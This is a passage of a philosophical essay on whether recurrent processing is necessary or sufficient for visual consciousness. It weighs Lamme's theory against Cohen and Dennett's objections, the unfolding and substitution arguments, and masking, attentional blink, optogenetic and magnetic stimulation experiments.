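Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012) that the science must explain experience itself. Lamme had given a reason for this in 2006, when he argued that if attention, memory and language are part of consciousness, researchers could study those functions and stop studying consciousness. He also thought that any sharp line between conscious and unconscious cognitive functions would often be a matter of taste. In *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme*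 (2012), Cohen and Dennett discussed the definitions of reportability, accessibility and sufficiency.

Cohen and Dennett are right that the patient provides no positive evidence for an experience of red. Lamme's supporters have to extrapolate from cases in which people can report what they see. Scientists often extrapolate to cases they can't check, so this alone doesn't put the theory outside science. But people who report what they see have both loops and access, so those cases support T and the view that experience requires access equally well, and they don't settle whether the patient experiences red.

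Her denial doesn't settle the matter either. The surgeons have cut the route by which an experience of red could have influenced what she says, so she would deny seeing red whether or not her colour areas had the experience. Similarly, if someone cuts the wire between a thermometer and its display, we can't infer the temperature from the blank display. Cohen and Dennett would object that an experience, unlike a temperature, has to be an experience for someone, and they ask what it could mean to have one without realising it. That is a serious question, but it's an argument about the concept of experience, not a result of the experiment.

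More ordinary experiments could help if they gave independent evidence of experience without access. In a classic task, people briefly see 9 to 12 letters and can report only some of them. But if a cue then picks out a group, they can report all of it. Lamme and Block take this as evidence that people experience all the letters. Cohen and Dennett reply that people may store the letters unconsciously until the cue appears. They cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some letters with letter-like shapes, and participants still claimed to see only letters. This weakens the case for a detailed experience of every letter, though participants might have experienced the shapes without noticing they were not letters.

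Supporters of recurrent processing theory can also give up part of what Cohen and Dennett attack. Pitts, Lutsyshyna and Hillyard point out that the core of the theory isn't committed to experience without attention, although some of its main advocates are. Supporters could say that experience requires both recurrence and attention. The isolated colour area would then be no problem if its isolation also kept attention from reaching it. But supporters who say this would have to give up T's claim that recurrence is enough.

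Cohen and Dennett's argument is not a defence of F, because they have different functions in mind. The isolated colour area could still group patches of the same colour, but they would deny that this produced any experience. In their view, a completely paralysed patient can be conscious without any outward behaviour, because she can still attend to what she hears and remember it. A feedforward solver that groups dashes and gives a yes or no answer lacks most of these abilities, so Cohen and Dennett would have little reason to think it sees. If they are right that experience depends on such abilities, both T and F are false.

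## The unfolding argument applied to grouping, and the replies to it

Cohen and Dennett imagine one patient whose case is such that no behaviour could show whether Lamme's theory is right. The unfolding argument, published in 2019 by Doerig and colleagues, who also devised the cancelled loop, is meant to show that no possible experiment could settle the matter either. It is directed against causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact and not on its input-output function. Doerig and colleagues count integrated information theory and Lamme's theory among these. Unfolding a recurrent network means replacing it with a feedforward one that has the same input-output function, and the simplest way to do this is to unroll its loops into layers.

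### From four premises to a dilemma

The argument has four premises:

- Science relies on physical measurements, and research on consciousness ties its measurements to what people report.
- For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
- Only a measurement of brain activity or of other inner workings can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function.
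- Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain's part in consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Suppose an experiment seems to support T because people report a figure only when signals loop through their visual areas. The premise about equivalence implies that some feedforward system would give the same reports in the same conditions. A supporter of T must then say whether that system has experiences. If she says it might, she has given up T, and if she says it has none, she can't support the claim, because reports are the only admissible evidence and the system's reports match a person's. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science.

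They add that a supporter who denies that the feedforward system has experience is arguing in a circle, since her only reason for denying it is that she already believes the theory. The same problem would arise between rival causal structure theories. Lamme's theory and the various versions of φ differ on which systems are conscious, and on these premises no experiment could show which is right.

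The unfolding argument resembles the well-known argument about zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Philosophers use zombies to argue against every physical or functional account of consciousness, and a common reply is that zombies are impossible. Doerig and colleagues point out that this reply doesn't work for unfolded networks, because it can be proved mathematically that they are possible.

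They also think the unfolding argument spares functional theories, since unfolding changes a network's structure but not its function. For example, they sketch a global workspace without loops, in which each layer copies its contents to the next so that other networks can read them at any layer. Their view that a theory has to describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it" is a very strong form of the function reading.

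### The textured figure and the auditory implant

Doerig and colleagues apply the unfolding argument to Lamme's evidence from textured figures. Late V1 signals accompany seeing such a figure and disappear under masking or anaesthesia. Doerig and colleagues argue that these signals can't support Lamme's theory, because other possible systems would report seeing the figure without recurrence, or have recurrence without reporting the figure. The table compares these possible systems with the human ones.

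| System | Report | Recurrent processing of the figure | Sees the figure, on Lamme's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, figure in plain view | Figure | Yes | Yes |
| Person, figure hidden by a mask | No figure | No | No |
| Feedforward network | Figure | No | No |
| Recurrent network | No figure | Yes | Yes |

The recurrent network is not much of a problem for the theory. Lamme already thinks that people can see a figure and fail to report it, as with the squares around the letters, so he could say that the network does too. The feedforward network is more of a problem, because it gives every report that a person who sees the figure would give, yet the theory implies that it sees nothing.

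In their other example, surgeons replace the brain areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives the same nerve signals as the original tissue and sends out the same signals in response. The rest of the brain is unaffected, so the patient goes on saying that she enjoys the sound of rain. A supporter of a causal structure theory has to either accept that she still hears as before or claim that her hearing has changed in a way that neither she nor anyone else can detect.

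This example is less decisive against Lamme's theory than it looks. Sensory areas receive feedback from other parts of the brain, and an implant that fully replaces them has to respond to that feedback. Signals therefore still travel from the implant to higher areas and back. The surgeons have removed only the loops within the replaced tissue, so T doesn't imply that the patient has lost her experience.

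Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the auditory areas may not be isolated enough for the example, but say that one can unfold the whole brain instead. The resulting feedforward brain would have no loops, but it would still describe what red looks like and respond to masks and textured figures as a person does.

### What working grouping networks add

The equivalence premise requires a feedforward network to have the same input-output function as the recurrent system, including its reports. A Pathfinder network only outputs yes or no. It has no output for reporting how clear a curve looked, or that a masked curve went unseen. Its success therefore illustrates the premise but doesn't establish it.

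Doerig and colleagues' practical example has a similar weakness. In 2013, researchers trained a feedforward network to play Atari video games better than people, and in 2015 others matched its performance with a recurrent network. Doerig and colleagues call the two systems empirically identical to a close approximation. But two players can reach the same score with different moves, and networks that group equally well can struggle with different images, as ResNet-152 and its recurrent counterpart did. An experimenter could tell such networks apart by their outputs alone.

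An unrolled copy of a recurrent Pathfinder network does meet the standard, because it gives the same answer as the original to every image. But the original only classifies images of dashed curves, so the match doesn't extend to anything else a person might report.

The unfolding argument rests on mathematical theorems decades older than Pathfinder, so its strength doesn't depend on how well feedforward networks perform at grouping. Their success at grouping is therefore a separate challenge to T. That challenge requires a working network and the assumption that grouping is enough for experience (F), whereas the unfolding argument instead requires premises about what counts as evidence.

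### How far the equivalence extends

The theorems show that feedforward and recurrent networks are both universal approximators, so with enough units either kind can match an input-output function as closely as one likes. Because the match is approximate, a copy might report a faint figure slightly more often than the original. This limitation isn't serious, because people give different answers to the same faint figure from one trial to the next, and a copy's errors could be made too small to detect against this variation.

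Running time is a more important limit. A person's response depends on what she saw and heard earlier, and a loop can carry that information forward for as long as it runs. A feedforward network with a fixed number of layers can use only a limited stretch of the past. If we divide brain activity into steps of 10 milliseconds, an unrolled copy needs 200 layers for a two-second trial and 360,000 for an hour. The copy must also start from the person's state at the beginning of the trial, including her memory of the instructions.

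The equivalence therefore holds only for a period fixed in advance. That is enough for the argument, because every experiment and every life has a finite length.

Learning makes the copy even larger. A brain's connections change as it works, so a copy with fixed connections would gradually stop matching it. An engineer could solve this by treating the strength of each connection as one more value that every layer updates and passes on. The copy would then need units for the brain's connections as well as for its neurons, and each neuron has thousands of connections.

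Experiments that interfere with the brain directly raise a further difficulty. Doerig and colleagues treat magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as additional inputs, so that these experiments also test an input-output function. But an unrolled network contains many copies of each original unit. In the five-cell strip with every cell filled, destroying unit 3 of the loop prevents the label from reaching cells 3, 4 and 5. Destroying the copy of unit 3 in the first layer of the unrolled network changes nothing, because the label doesn't reach cell 3 until the second layer. A designer could restore the match only by making the same damage affect every copy of the unit. Two systems can therefore agree on every image and still respond differently to an injury the designer didn't anticipate.

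The most obvious limit is size. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even an unfolded copy that ran for only two seconds would need some 17 trillion units. Doerig and colleagues accept that probably nobody will ever observe an unfolded cortex, but they think this is irrelevant because the argument concerns what is possible in principle.

Interpreting recurrence as algorithmic saves T only if network size matters. On this interpretation, an unrolled network with tied weights still counts as recurrent, because its layers repeat one operation. But the theorems also guarantee feedforward networks with a single layer between input and output, which repeat no operation. Such a network could be far larger than the unrolled one, but it is otherwise just as good a counterexample.

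### Whether brain activity may count as evidence

Lamme gives neural measures the same weight as behaviour, so he would reject the premise that bars measures of brain activity from empirical tests. Kleiner (2020), in *Brain states matter. A reply to the unfolding argument*, also considers this premise unwarranted and proves that the argument fails without it. He further proves that the premises together would create the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness, not only for causal structure theories.

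The premise is plausible if it means only that researchers may not assume from the start that loops indicate experience. Lamme doesn't assume this. He first uses trustworthy reports to learn which activity goes with seeing, and Doerig and colleagues themselves accept measurements that reliably correlate with reports. To exclude his method, they would need the stronger premise that brain activity can never become evidence of experience, however well it has agreed with reports before, and they give no good reason to accept that.

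Kleiner's reply therefore makes Lamme's evidence about people admissible, but it doesn't settle whether the feedforward copy sees. Scanning the copy would only confirm that it has no loops, which nobody disputes. In people, loops occur together with an organised percept and a truthful report, so the human cases don't show whether a copy with the organisation and the report but no loops sees.

The reply helps Lamme's theory more than it helps integrated information theory. Electrodes can record late activity in V1, but Albantakis acknowledges that researchers can calculate φ rigorously only for very small systems. For brains, they have to use approximate measures.

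### Whether first-person experience can fill the gap

Another reply, from Albantakis, is that a healthy adult who says she sees a square can check this against her own experience, so her report has a kind of support that an unconscious copy's report would lack. On this view, the two reports are not equally good evidence, even if they use the same words.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that science depends on measurement, and that researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. An experience considered apart from these therefore can't be the foundation of a theory or be treated as an established truth independent of data.

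Herzog and colleagues' more damaging charge is that if a system's experience can vary while everything measurable about it stays the same, then experience has no causal power and we can't trust reports about it. But integrated information theory starts from axioms, such as the unity of experience, that its supporters accept on the basis of such reports. Accepting the theory would therefore mean rejecting its axioms. They call this position "dissociative epiphenomenalism" and extend the charge to other causal structure theories.

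Lamme's theory has no axioms of this kind, so it doesn't undermine itself in the same way. But it starts from people's reports in clear cases, and one can ask why anyone should trust those reports if a copy could give the same ones without experience. A supporter of T can reply that loops help to cause people's reports, while the copy's reports have a different cause. Similarly, a recording can play the words "I see you" when nobody sees anything, but that is no reason to doubt a person who says them.

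Albantakis's reply mainly helps integrated information theory, which claims to derive its physical requirements from features that anyone can find in their own experience. Lamme's theory gets much less support from introspection, because a viewer can be certain that she sees a square but can't tell by introspection whether the experience comes from the recurrent loops or from the organisation they produce.

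### Whether matching behaviour is the right test

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, object to how the argument treats behaviour. According to a blogger's summary, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think the argument reflects a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. They rewrite the premise about indistinguishable systems to cover systems with the same input-output functions "except where conscious experience is concerned". The blogger adds that they consider it fair to favour a human over a machine because of what we know about the human's inner structure. The blogger reads this as an implicit argument against the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

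The rewritten premise helps Lamme's theory and integrated information theory equally, but not much. It assumes that two systems could behave alike but differ in experience, which Doerig and colleagues say nobody could ever discover. It therefore restates the disagreement without giving a reason to take either side.

Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, also defended the importance of causal structure. Two years later, Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argued that Doerig and colleagues understand function too narrowly. A behaviourist identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, but a functionalist also considers its relations to other internal states, and so needn't treat two networks with the same outputs as equivalent.

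Usher and colleagues also distinguish the claim that consciousness doesn't depend on material from the claim that it doesn't depend on network structure. A theory can allow consciousness in silicon as well as in neurons but still require the parts to form loops. On this view, recurrence is a functional property, specified in more detail than behaviour. This fits Lamme's theory well, since its proponents have recently classified it as functionalist, but it fits integrated information theory less well because that theory requires physical loops.

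Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would count against functionalist theories. To take an extreme example, a lookup table that stores a response to every possible input could in principle have the same input-output function as a system with a global workspace. Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that the table implements a workspace.

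F has the same problem. A Pathfinder image has 22,500 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a table with an answer for every possible image would need a number of entries 6,774 digits long, but it would be finite. The table would always answer correctly without grouping any dashes. F implies that the table has no visual experience, while a network that gave the same answers by grouping would have visual experience. If matching behaviour is enough to refute T, it also refutes F, so the unfolding argument can't be a reason to prefer F to T. The only theories it doesn't refute are those on which systems with the same input-output function always have the same experience.

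Doerig and colleagues could respond that they hold these theories to the same standard as every other scientific theory. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) draw up a checklist and apply it to 13 theories in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. They say the criteria are strongly linked to behaviour but don't require anyone to accept behaviourism or functionalism. They also say that a theory's mechanism must be both necessary and sufficient to explain the data.

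Biologists don't usually require a mechanism to be necessary in every possible system. Haemoglobin explains how human blood carries oxygen, although octopus blood uses a copper-based protein instead. Similarly, loops could explain how people see even if some other system could see without them. But this defence protects only a claim about people. T is a stronger claim, like saying that carrying oxygen is the same thing as having haemoglobin, which is false because octopus blood carries oxygen without it. However, biologists can measure the oxygen in octopus blood, while nobody has an independent measure of experience in the feedforward copy.

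### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem. They describe an experiment on consciousness as producing two kinds of data. The experimenter applies a theory to data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan, to predict what the system experiences, and uses other data, usually a report, to infer what it experiences. A result counts against the theory when the prediction and the inference differ.

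A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Suppose a person and her feedforward copy both report a textured square. The experimenter infers from their reports that both see it, but the theory predicts that only the person does. The same inference can't match both predictions, so either the theory or the experimenter is wrong about one of the systems.

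Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary independently of the reports, then either every such inference is wrong or the theory is already false. They assume little about the theory, roughly that it doesn't make the same prediction about everything, so the result applies to most current theories, including versions of the global workspace theory. The substitute could also be a general-purpose computer that simulated the brain, instead of a feedforward network.

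A theorist might try to avoid the objection by defining consciousness as whatever a system can report, so that prediction and inference could never disagree. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or impossible to falsify, because a researcher could evaluate it before running any experiment, knowing only which results were possible. They attribute the problem to the field's practice of inferring experience from reports and behaviour, rather than to one particular theory.

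Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, gives a functionalist answer, pointing out that internal data can change without changing a theory's prediction. If a second network does the same job with more hidden units, its internal activity is different, but a theory based only on abstract functional states makes the same prediction about both networks. Ganesh proves that substitutions don't exist for such theories.

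In the proof, Ganesh treats any change that preserves every input and output as also preserving the functional structure. By that standard, a lookup table with the right outputs seems to have the same structure as the network it imitates. Someone who holds that organising a scene matters for experience can't accept this, since the table organises nothing. The proof therefore protects a functionalism close to behaviourism, but it doesn't protect F.

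Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, show the problem in two small circuits. Each circuit controls a tollbooth barrier that lifts after eight coins, and goes through eight internal states stored in three bits. The circuits differ only in which bit pattern represents each state.

In one circuit, the bits depend on one another in both directions, and φ is above zero. The other works like an ordinary binary counter. Its first bit flips with every coin, its second when the first is 1, and its third when the first two are both 1. No later bit affects an earlier one, so φ is zero. Both circuits use three bits, so a supporter of integrated information theory can't attribute the difference to size or efficiency.

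If researchers infer experience from what the tollbooth does, the theory is false, because it makes different predictions about circuits that do the same thing. If they infer it from the pattern of bits, they are testing the theory with its own measure, and no result could refute it. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory's prediction should never change when the evidence for experience stays the same.

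The example counts less clearly against Lamme's theory. Each bit in the counter holds its value and uses it to compute its next value, so its output later returns to it as input. A network with a unit like this is recurrent in the usual sense. If T requires only this kind of recurrence, it makes the same prediction about both circuits, and Hanson and Walker's objection doesn't apply. If recurrent processing has to be an exchange between different units, as it is in Lamme's account of the brain, then the counter has none, and T is open to the same objection as integrated information theory.

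### Whether results from people extend to machines

Usher and colleagues propose using a wider range of evidence, including neural, behavioural and first-person evidence, and evaluating theories on people rather than on systems very different from us. An unfolded brain would then no longer count against a theory, however it behaved.

Kleiner and Hoel had already considered and rejected this restriction. They argue that it implies that the behaviour of anything non-human carries no information about consciousness. Researchers would then have to keep a theory that predicted an injured animal felt no pain, however the animal behaved. They also doubt that the restriction would work, because even within human brains, internal activity may vary while reports stay the same, especially when experimenters interfere with that activity using magnetic pulses.

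The objection about animals is a good objection to an absolute restriction, but researchers can give behaviour more weight the more closely a system resembles a person. The visual areas of monkeys are much like ours, so a monkey's response to a textured figure is good evidence. A network trained on dashed curves resembles us far less, so its responses are weaker evidence. The objection about human brains may help Lamme's theory. If researchers found people who clearly saw a figure without any recurrent processing of it, they would have experimental evidence against the theory, and because it could fail in this way, it is not outside science.

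The restriction weakens Lamme's theory less than it weakens integrated information theory, which is meant to apply to any physical system. Most of Lamme's evidence comes from people and monkeys, and he could state his theory as a claim about their visual systems. But a version limited to people and similar animals implies nothing about whether ResNet-152 or an unfolded brain sees. A supporter who denies that either one sees has to extend the theory beyond the systems in which anyone has tested it.

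Scientists often extend theories in this way, and usually some later observation could reveal a mistake. But no behaviour could reveal a mistake about a feedforward copy that behaves exactly like a person. Doerig and colleagues think this makes it unscientific to deny that the copy sees. Albantakis, writing in 2025, thinks that such claims can be justified if the theory explains human experience better than its rivals, and that more sophisticated machines won't resolve the dispute. Neither side can appeal to a direct test. The claim that the copy does see also goes beyond the human evidence, because every report that researchers have learned to trust came from a brain with loops.

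## How far the evidence for the theory depends on grouping needing recurrence

Most of the evidence for Lamme's theory comes from experiments in which people and monkeys look at textured figures or illusory shapes. This evidence supports the theory through two arguments, and feedforward success at grouping threatens only one of them.

The correlational argument is that recurrent signals occur in the brain when a person sees a figure and disappear when a mask or an anaesthetic stops her from seeing it, which makes them a good candidate for what seeing consists in. This argument doesn't depend on what the signals do, so the correlation would be just as strong if they had nothing to do with grouping.

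The explanatory argument is that recurrence accounts for the unity of what people see, because the brain uses recurrence to organise a scene. Lamme makes this argument in *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010) and says that recurrence solves such problems "better". This is a weaker claim than that only recurrence can solve them, but the argument would be stronger if nothing else could.

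### Late signals in the visual cortex of monkeys

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques trained to move their eyes to a square patch. The patch differed from its background in the slant of its line segments or the direction its dots moved. Lamme could then compare a neuron's response to the same elements when they belonged to the figure and when they belonged to the background.

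Lamme found that almost every cell responded more strongly to the figure. The extra response began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the cell's first response. It was present when the cell's own small region of the image lay anywhere inside the figure, and absent as soon as that region lay outside it.

According to *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity*, the extra activity begins at the edges of the figure. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* attributes the rest to feedback that groups similar elements and spreads activation through the figure's interior, so that the whole surface stands out.

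A delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds is only weak evidence of loops, since a slow forward route could also deliver signals late. The finding was important for a theory of consciousness because the extra response disappeared in conditions that also abolish seeing. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse, 1998) showed that anaesthesia removed this response but left the neurons selective for features such as orientation.

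But anaesthesia changes much in the brain besides recurrent processing, and the result may not hold for every visual area. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground signals in V4, a higher visual area, with a delay of 79 milliseconds. Those monkeys had received fentanyl, which relieves pain without causing unconsciousness, whereas the monkeys in the 1998 experiment had received isoflurane, which does cause it. The difference in results could come from the drug or from the area. Isoflurane may have blocked feedback from V4 to V1, in which case neurons in V4 might still have responded differently to figure and ground in the unconscious animals. Recording from V4 under isoflurane could test this. If the signals survived there, the brain would be doing some of the grouping without consciousness.

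Masking gave a cleaner comparison because the monkeys stayed awake. In 2002, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse briefly showed monkeys a textured figure and then covered it with another pattern. When the second pattern followed soon enough to make the figure invisible, the figure-ground signals in V1 disappeared, but the neurons' initial responses to the line segments did not change.

Even then, what was on the screen differed between the seen and unseen cases. Supèr and colleagues avoided this in a 2001 experiment in which the figure was equally salient whether a monkey found it or missed it. When the monkey missed it, the part of the V1 response later than about 100 milliseconds was absent. This late response returned on some missed trials once the monkeys became more cautious, so it doesn't simply reflect the decision to respond.

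### Masking in people

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) looked for the same pattern in people, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Participants tried to detect a textured square. Sometimes a mask hid it so well that they performed at chance. Visual areas beyond V1 still responded early to the hidden square, but the later signals that researchers associate with feedback were absent.

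Behavioural experiments also suggest that masking stops people from grouping. In *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016) hid the notched discs that normally produce an illusory shape from participants' awareness. Participants judged the orientation of the illusory contour in one experiment, and in another they located a target, which is easier when an illusory contour is present. Banica and Schwarzkopf found no sign that participants perceived illusory contours when they were unaware of the discs, and noted that this conflicts with some recordings from anaesthetised animals.

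Peterson and Campbell (2023), in *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, studied a different kind of figure-ground perception, the tendency to see the convex side of a border, the side that bulges outward, as the figure. With only two regions in a display, people do this only slightly more often than chance. The tendency grows with the number of regions, provided that the concave ones share a colour, so the visual system must be taking distant parts of the display into account. The masking experiments implicated loops between cortical areas in this effect of context, and loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure beneath it, in resolving ambiguous displays. But BEiT, a feedforward vision transformer, also prefers convex figures, so evidence that people use loops here doesn't establish that the preference requires them.

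Masking is also less selective than Lamme's argument requires. In *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, Tapia and Beck (2014) compare it with magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex and note proposals that both methods can affect feedforward as well as feedback signals, depending on the timing. A mask that leaves V1's first response intact may still disrupt feedforward processing in a higher area. If so, losing both the late signal and the experience would not show that the experience depended on the late signal.

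### Inattention and the attentional blink

If masking removes experience by disrupting local loops, distraction should, on Lamme's view, leave those loops intact, because he thinks visual areas complete figure-ground segregation without attention. The unreported squares in Scholte and colleagues' 2006 letter experiment fit this account, but someone who trusts the participants' reports can conclude from the same result that recurrent processing can occur without experience.

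In 2017 Fahrenfort and colleagues used the attentional blink to compare distraction with masking. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images, they often miss the second if it appears soon after the first. The target was an illusory triangle, and the researchers used a computer program called a classifier to detect from the EEG whether it was present. This worked during the attentional blink but not under masking. The result fits Lamme's account, but masking had also reduced performance to chance, whereas the blink had not. The signal might therefore have been missing only because the task was harder, and some of it returned in a control experiment with weaker masks.

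Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, repeated the comparison with conditions matched for difficulty. Thirty people watched a stream of red images containing two black targets and said whether each target contained an illusory triangle. The second target followed the first after 900 milliseconds, or after 200 or 300 milliseconds to produce an attentional blink. The researchers adjusted the contrast of the mask so that people did equally well in the masked condition and during the blink. Participants were also equally good in both conditions at judging whether their answers were right.

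The table compares these two conditions. Local contrast here means whether particular places in the image were bright or dark, which the forward pass can register.

| What the classifier detected | Time after the target appeared | Masking compared with the attentional blink |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 75–95 ms | No clear difference, and neither did much harm |
| Illusory triangle, first peak | 200–250 ms | Masking did more harm |
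| Illusory triangle, second peak | 375–475 ms | Both did about the same harm |

The targets also contained lines that formed an ordinary triangle when aligned. Masking also impaired the late stage at which the brain integrates these lines, but the attentional blink did not. Noorman and colleagues take the first triangle peak as a marker of local recurrent processing, and the second as a marker of loops involving frontal and parietal areas. EEG can't record the loops directly, so they base this on the signals' timing and distribution over the scalp, and on earlier research.

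Equal performance rules out the simplest objection to the 2017 result, and the first peak behaves as Lamme would predict. But equal performance also means that the first peak did not track what people could report. The triangle left a stronger local signal during the blink than under masking, yet participants detected it equally well in both conditions. The second peak tracked their performance much more closely, as a supporter of global workspace theory would expect if people see only what reaches frontal and parietal areas. Lamme can reply that people had more experience of the triangle during the blink than they could report. The experiment separates two neural processes well, but on its own it can't show which one is experience.

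### Recurrence without seeing and seeing without recurrence

In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2010) doubt that it is either. They argue that it may be unnecessary because people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene, such as that it shows a beach, from a purely feedforward response. Feedforward processing can extract a lot of information about a scene. But by the time a person says "beach", there has been plenty of time for recurrent processing too, so her report can't show that the experience came before it.

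Their argument that recurrent processing is not sufficient for consciousness is stronger. It rests on the recordings of recurrent processing for unseen objects, which were made during perceptual suppression. In perceptual suppression, an image in front of the eyes disappears from awareness, as one of the two pictures does in binocular rivalry.

Later work on conflict between the eyes gives a more general reason to be careful with correlations. Researchers once linked changes in early visual areas during such conflict directly to conscious perception, but Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small change in V1 activity in anaesthetised monkeys as well as awake ones. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports a larger effect in five anaesthetised mice. On average, the 127 recorded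 cells responded almost one standard deviation less to an image when the other eye received a conflicting one than when the image appeared alone.

These animals were unconscious, so the suppression can't have depended on what they saw. Whether it counts against T depends on how the brain produces it. If neurons in V1 suppress each other through horizontal connections, the process is recurrent by Lamme's definition and occurs without experience, so T is too broad. If the signals from the two eyes compete as they converge on the same cell, the suppression needs no loop. Either way, a signal that seems to track seeing in an awake animal may have little to do with seeing. Unlike the suppression, the figure-ground signals in V1 disappeared under anaesthesia, as a signal tied to seeing should.

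Other evidence suggests that people can group contours without being aware of them. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting*, describe experiments that compared brain responses to shapes made of oriented lines with responses to similar lines at random angles. Some participants were so occupied by another task that they reported no awareness of the shapes, but their brains still responded differently to the shapes at about 160 to 220 milliseconds. When participants were aware of the shapes, a second difference followed at about 200 to 300 milliseconds.

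Pitts and his co-authors interpret the first signal as contour integration before awareness. If they are right and recurrent processing produces the signal, neither recurrence nor this kind of grouping is enough for experience, and both T and F need to be narrower. If a forward pass produces it, even human brains can group some contours without recurrence. Lamme could reject both conclusions by saying that the participants saw the shapes but could not report them. He would then have to explain why the second signal isn't a better candidate for the start of experience.

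### Interfering with recurrent signals

The experiments so far compare recorded signals with behaviour. Disrupting recurrence tests its role more directly. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger and colleagues (2021) did this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. The mice could not reliably separate figure from ground without the late part of the V1 response. When the researchers silenced higher visual areas instead, the figure-ground signal in V1 became weaker, so at least part of it depends on feedback.

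This is some of the best evidence that grouping in brains depends on recurrence, but it isn't conclusive, because silencing V1 late also stops V1 from sending anything forward. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, mice responded to a change in an image, a task that didn't involve grouping. Silencing V1 from 200 milliseconds after the change left its first response intact and hurt performance only in sessions in which the mice reacted slowly. An animal that is still deciding may need late signals from V1 whether or not those signals travel in loops.

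Neither experiment shows what the mice experienced. A mouse that fails to find a textured square may see nothing, or it may see the line segments and fail to organise them. Lamme's theory and the function reading both predict that the mouse loses normal vision, because the loops and the organised percept disappear together.

People can describe what they see, but the available methods are cruder. Researchers can disrupt the visual cortex with a magnetic pulse to the back of the head. According to *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review, a single pulse about 90 milliseconds after an image appears can impair people's performance much as a visual mask does. The review also describes a 2001 experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh as the first evidence that awareness requires feedback to V1. They made people see moving flashes by applying a pulse over a motion-sensitive area, and a second pulse over V1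 shortly afterwards disrupted people's awareness of the motion. This result supports the correlational argument and doesn't depend on grouping.

Later results are mixed. Hurme and colleagues reported in 2017 that early activity in V1 is necessary for both conscious and unconscious vision, while late activity is necessary only for conscious vision. This is close to what Lamme would predict. But in 2019 they reported that both conscious and unconscious perception of motion require activity in V1 during early feedback.

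*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (Allen, Viola and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered study designed to test the theory. Fifty people completed 1,920 trials each. On half of the trials, an arrow appeared for 20 milliseconds among flickering bars. Participants said whether they had seen the arrow and whether they had seen anything at all, then guessed whether it pointed left or right. A coil delivered a magnetic pulse to the brain 110 milliseconds after the arrow. Most conditions included another pulse, either early (at 30 or 70 milliseconds) or late (at 150 or 190). On other trials, the researchers turned the coil so that it had almost no effect on the brain.

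With the 110-millisecond pulse alone, participants who denied seeing anything still guessed the direction correctly about 65% of the time. A pulse at 30 milliseconds reduced this accuracy more than one at 190 did, as Lamme's account of unconscious forward processing predicts. But early pulses also impaired conscious detection more, lowering detection scores by 0.06 more than late pulses did. Allen and colleagues calculated these scores by subtracting the rate at which people falsely reported an arrow from the rate at which they correctly reported one, and set the brightness so that each person scored about 0.5 without effective stimulation.

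Late pulses seemed to make people more willing to say they had seen something, whatever was on the screen. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest that early processing may be responsible for perception, and later recurrent processing for the decision to report it. The evidence for the claim about reporting is weak, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and one of their standard statistical tests gives only slight support for a difference. The claim also fits poorly with the monkey data, in which greater caution changed what the animals reported without removing the late signal.

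Lamme's supporters have a good answer to the first part, which is that an early pulse deprives the loops of the information they work on, so it should impair conscious vision even if experience is recurrent processing. Allen and colleagues anticipate this answer but think the distinction between what enables a conscious process and what constitutes it is hard to maintain. But Block's comparison with fire relies on the same distinction, and it is clear enough there because dry fuel helps to cause a fire without being the fire.

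They also acknowledge that the pulse at 110 milliseconds interfered with recurrence to some extent in every active condition, leaving less for the late pulses to disrupt. The experiment is therefore a poor refutation of the theory. Still, the late pulses could easily have removed conscious detection and spared the guesses. Lamme's supporters could reasonably have counted that result in the theory's favor, so they should count the actual result as modest evidence against it.

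### What a feedforward solver changes

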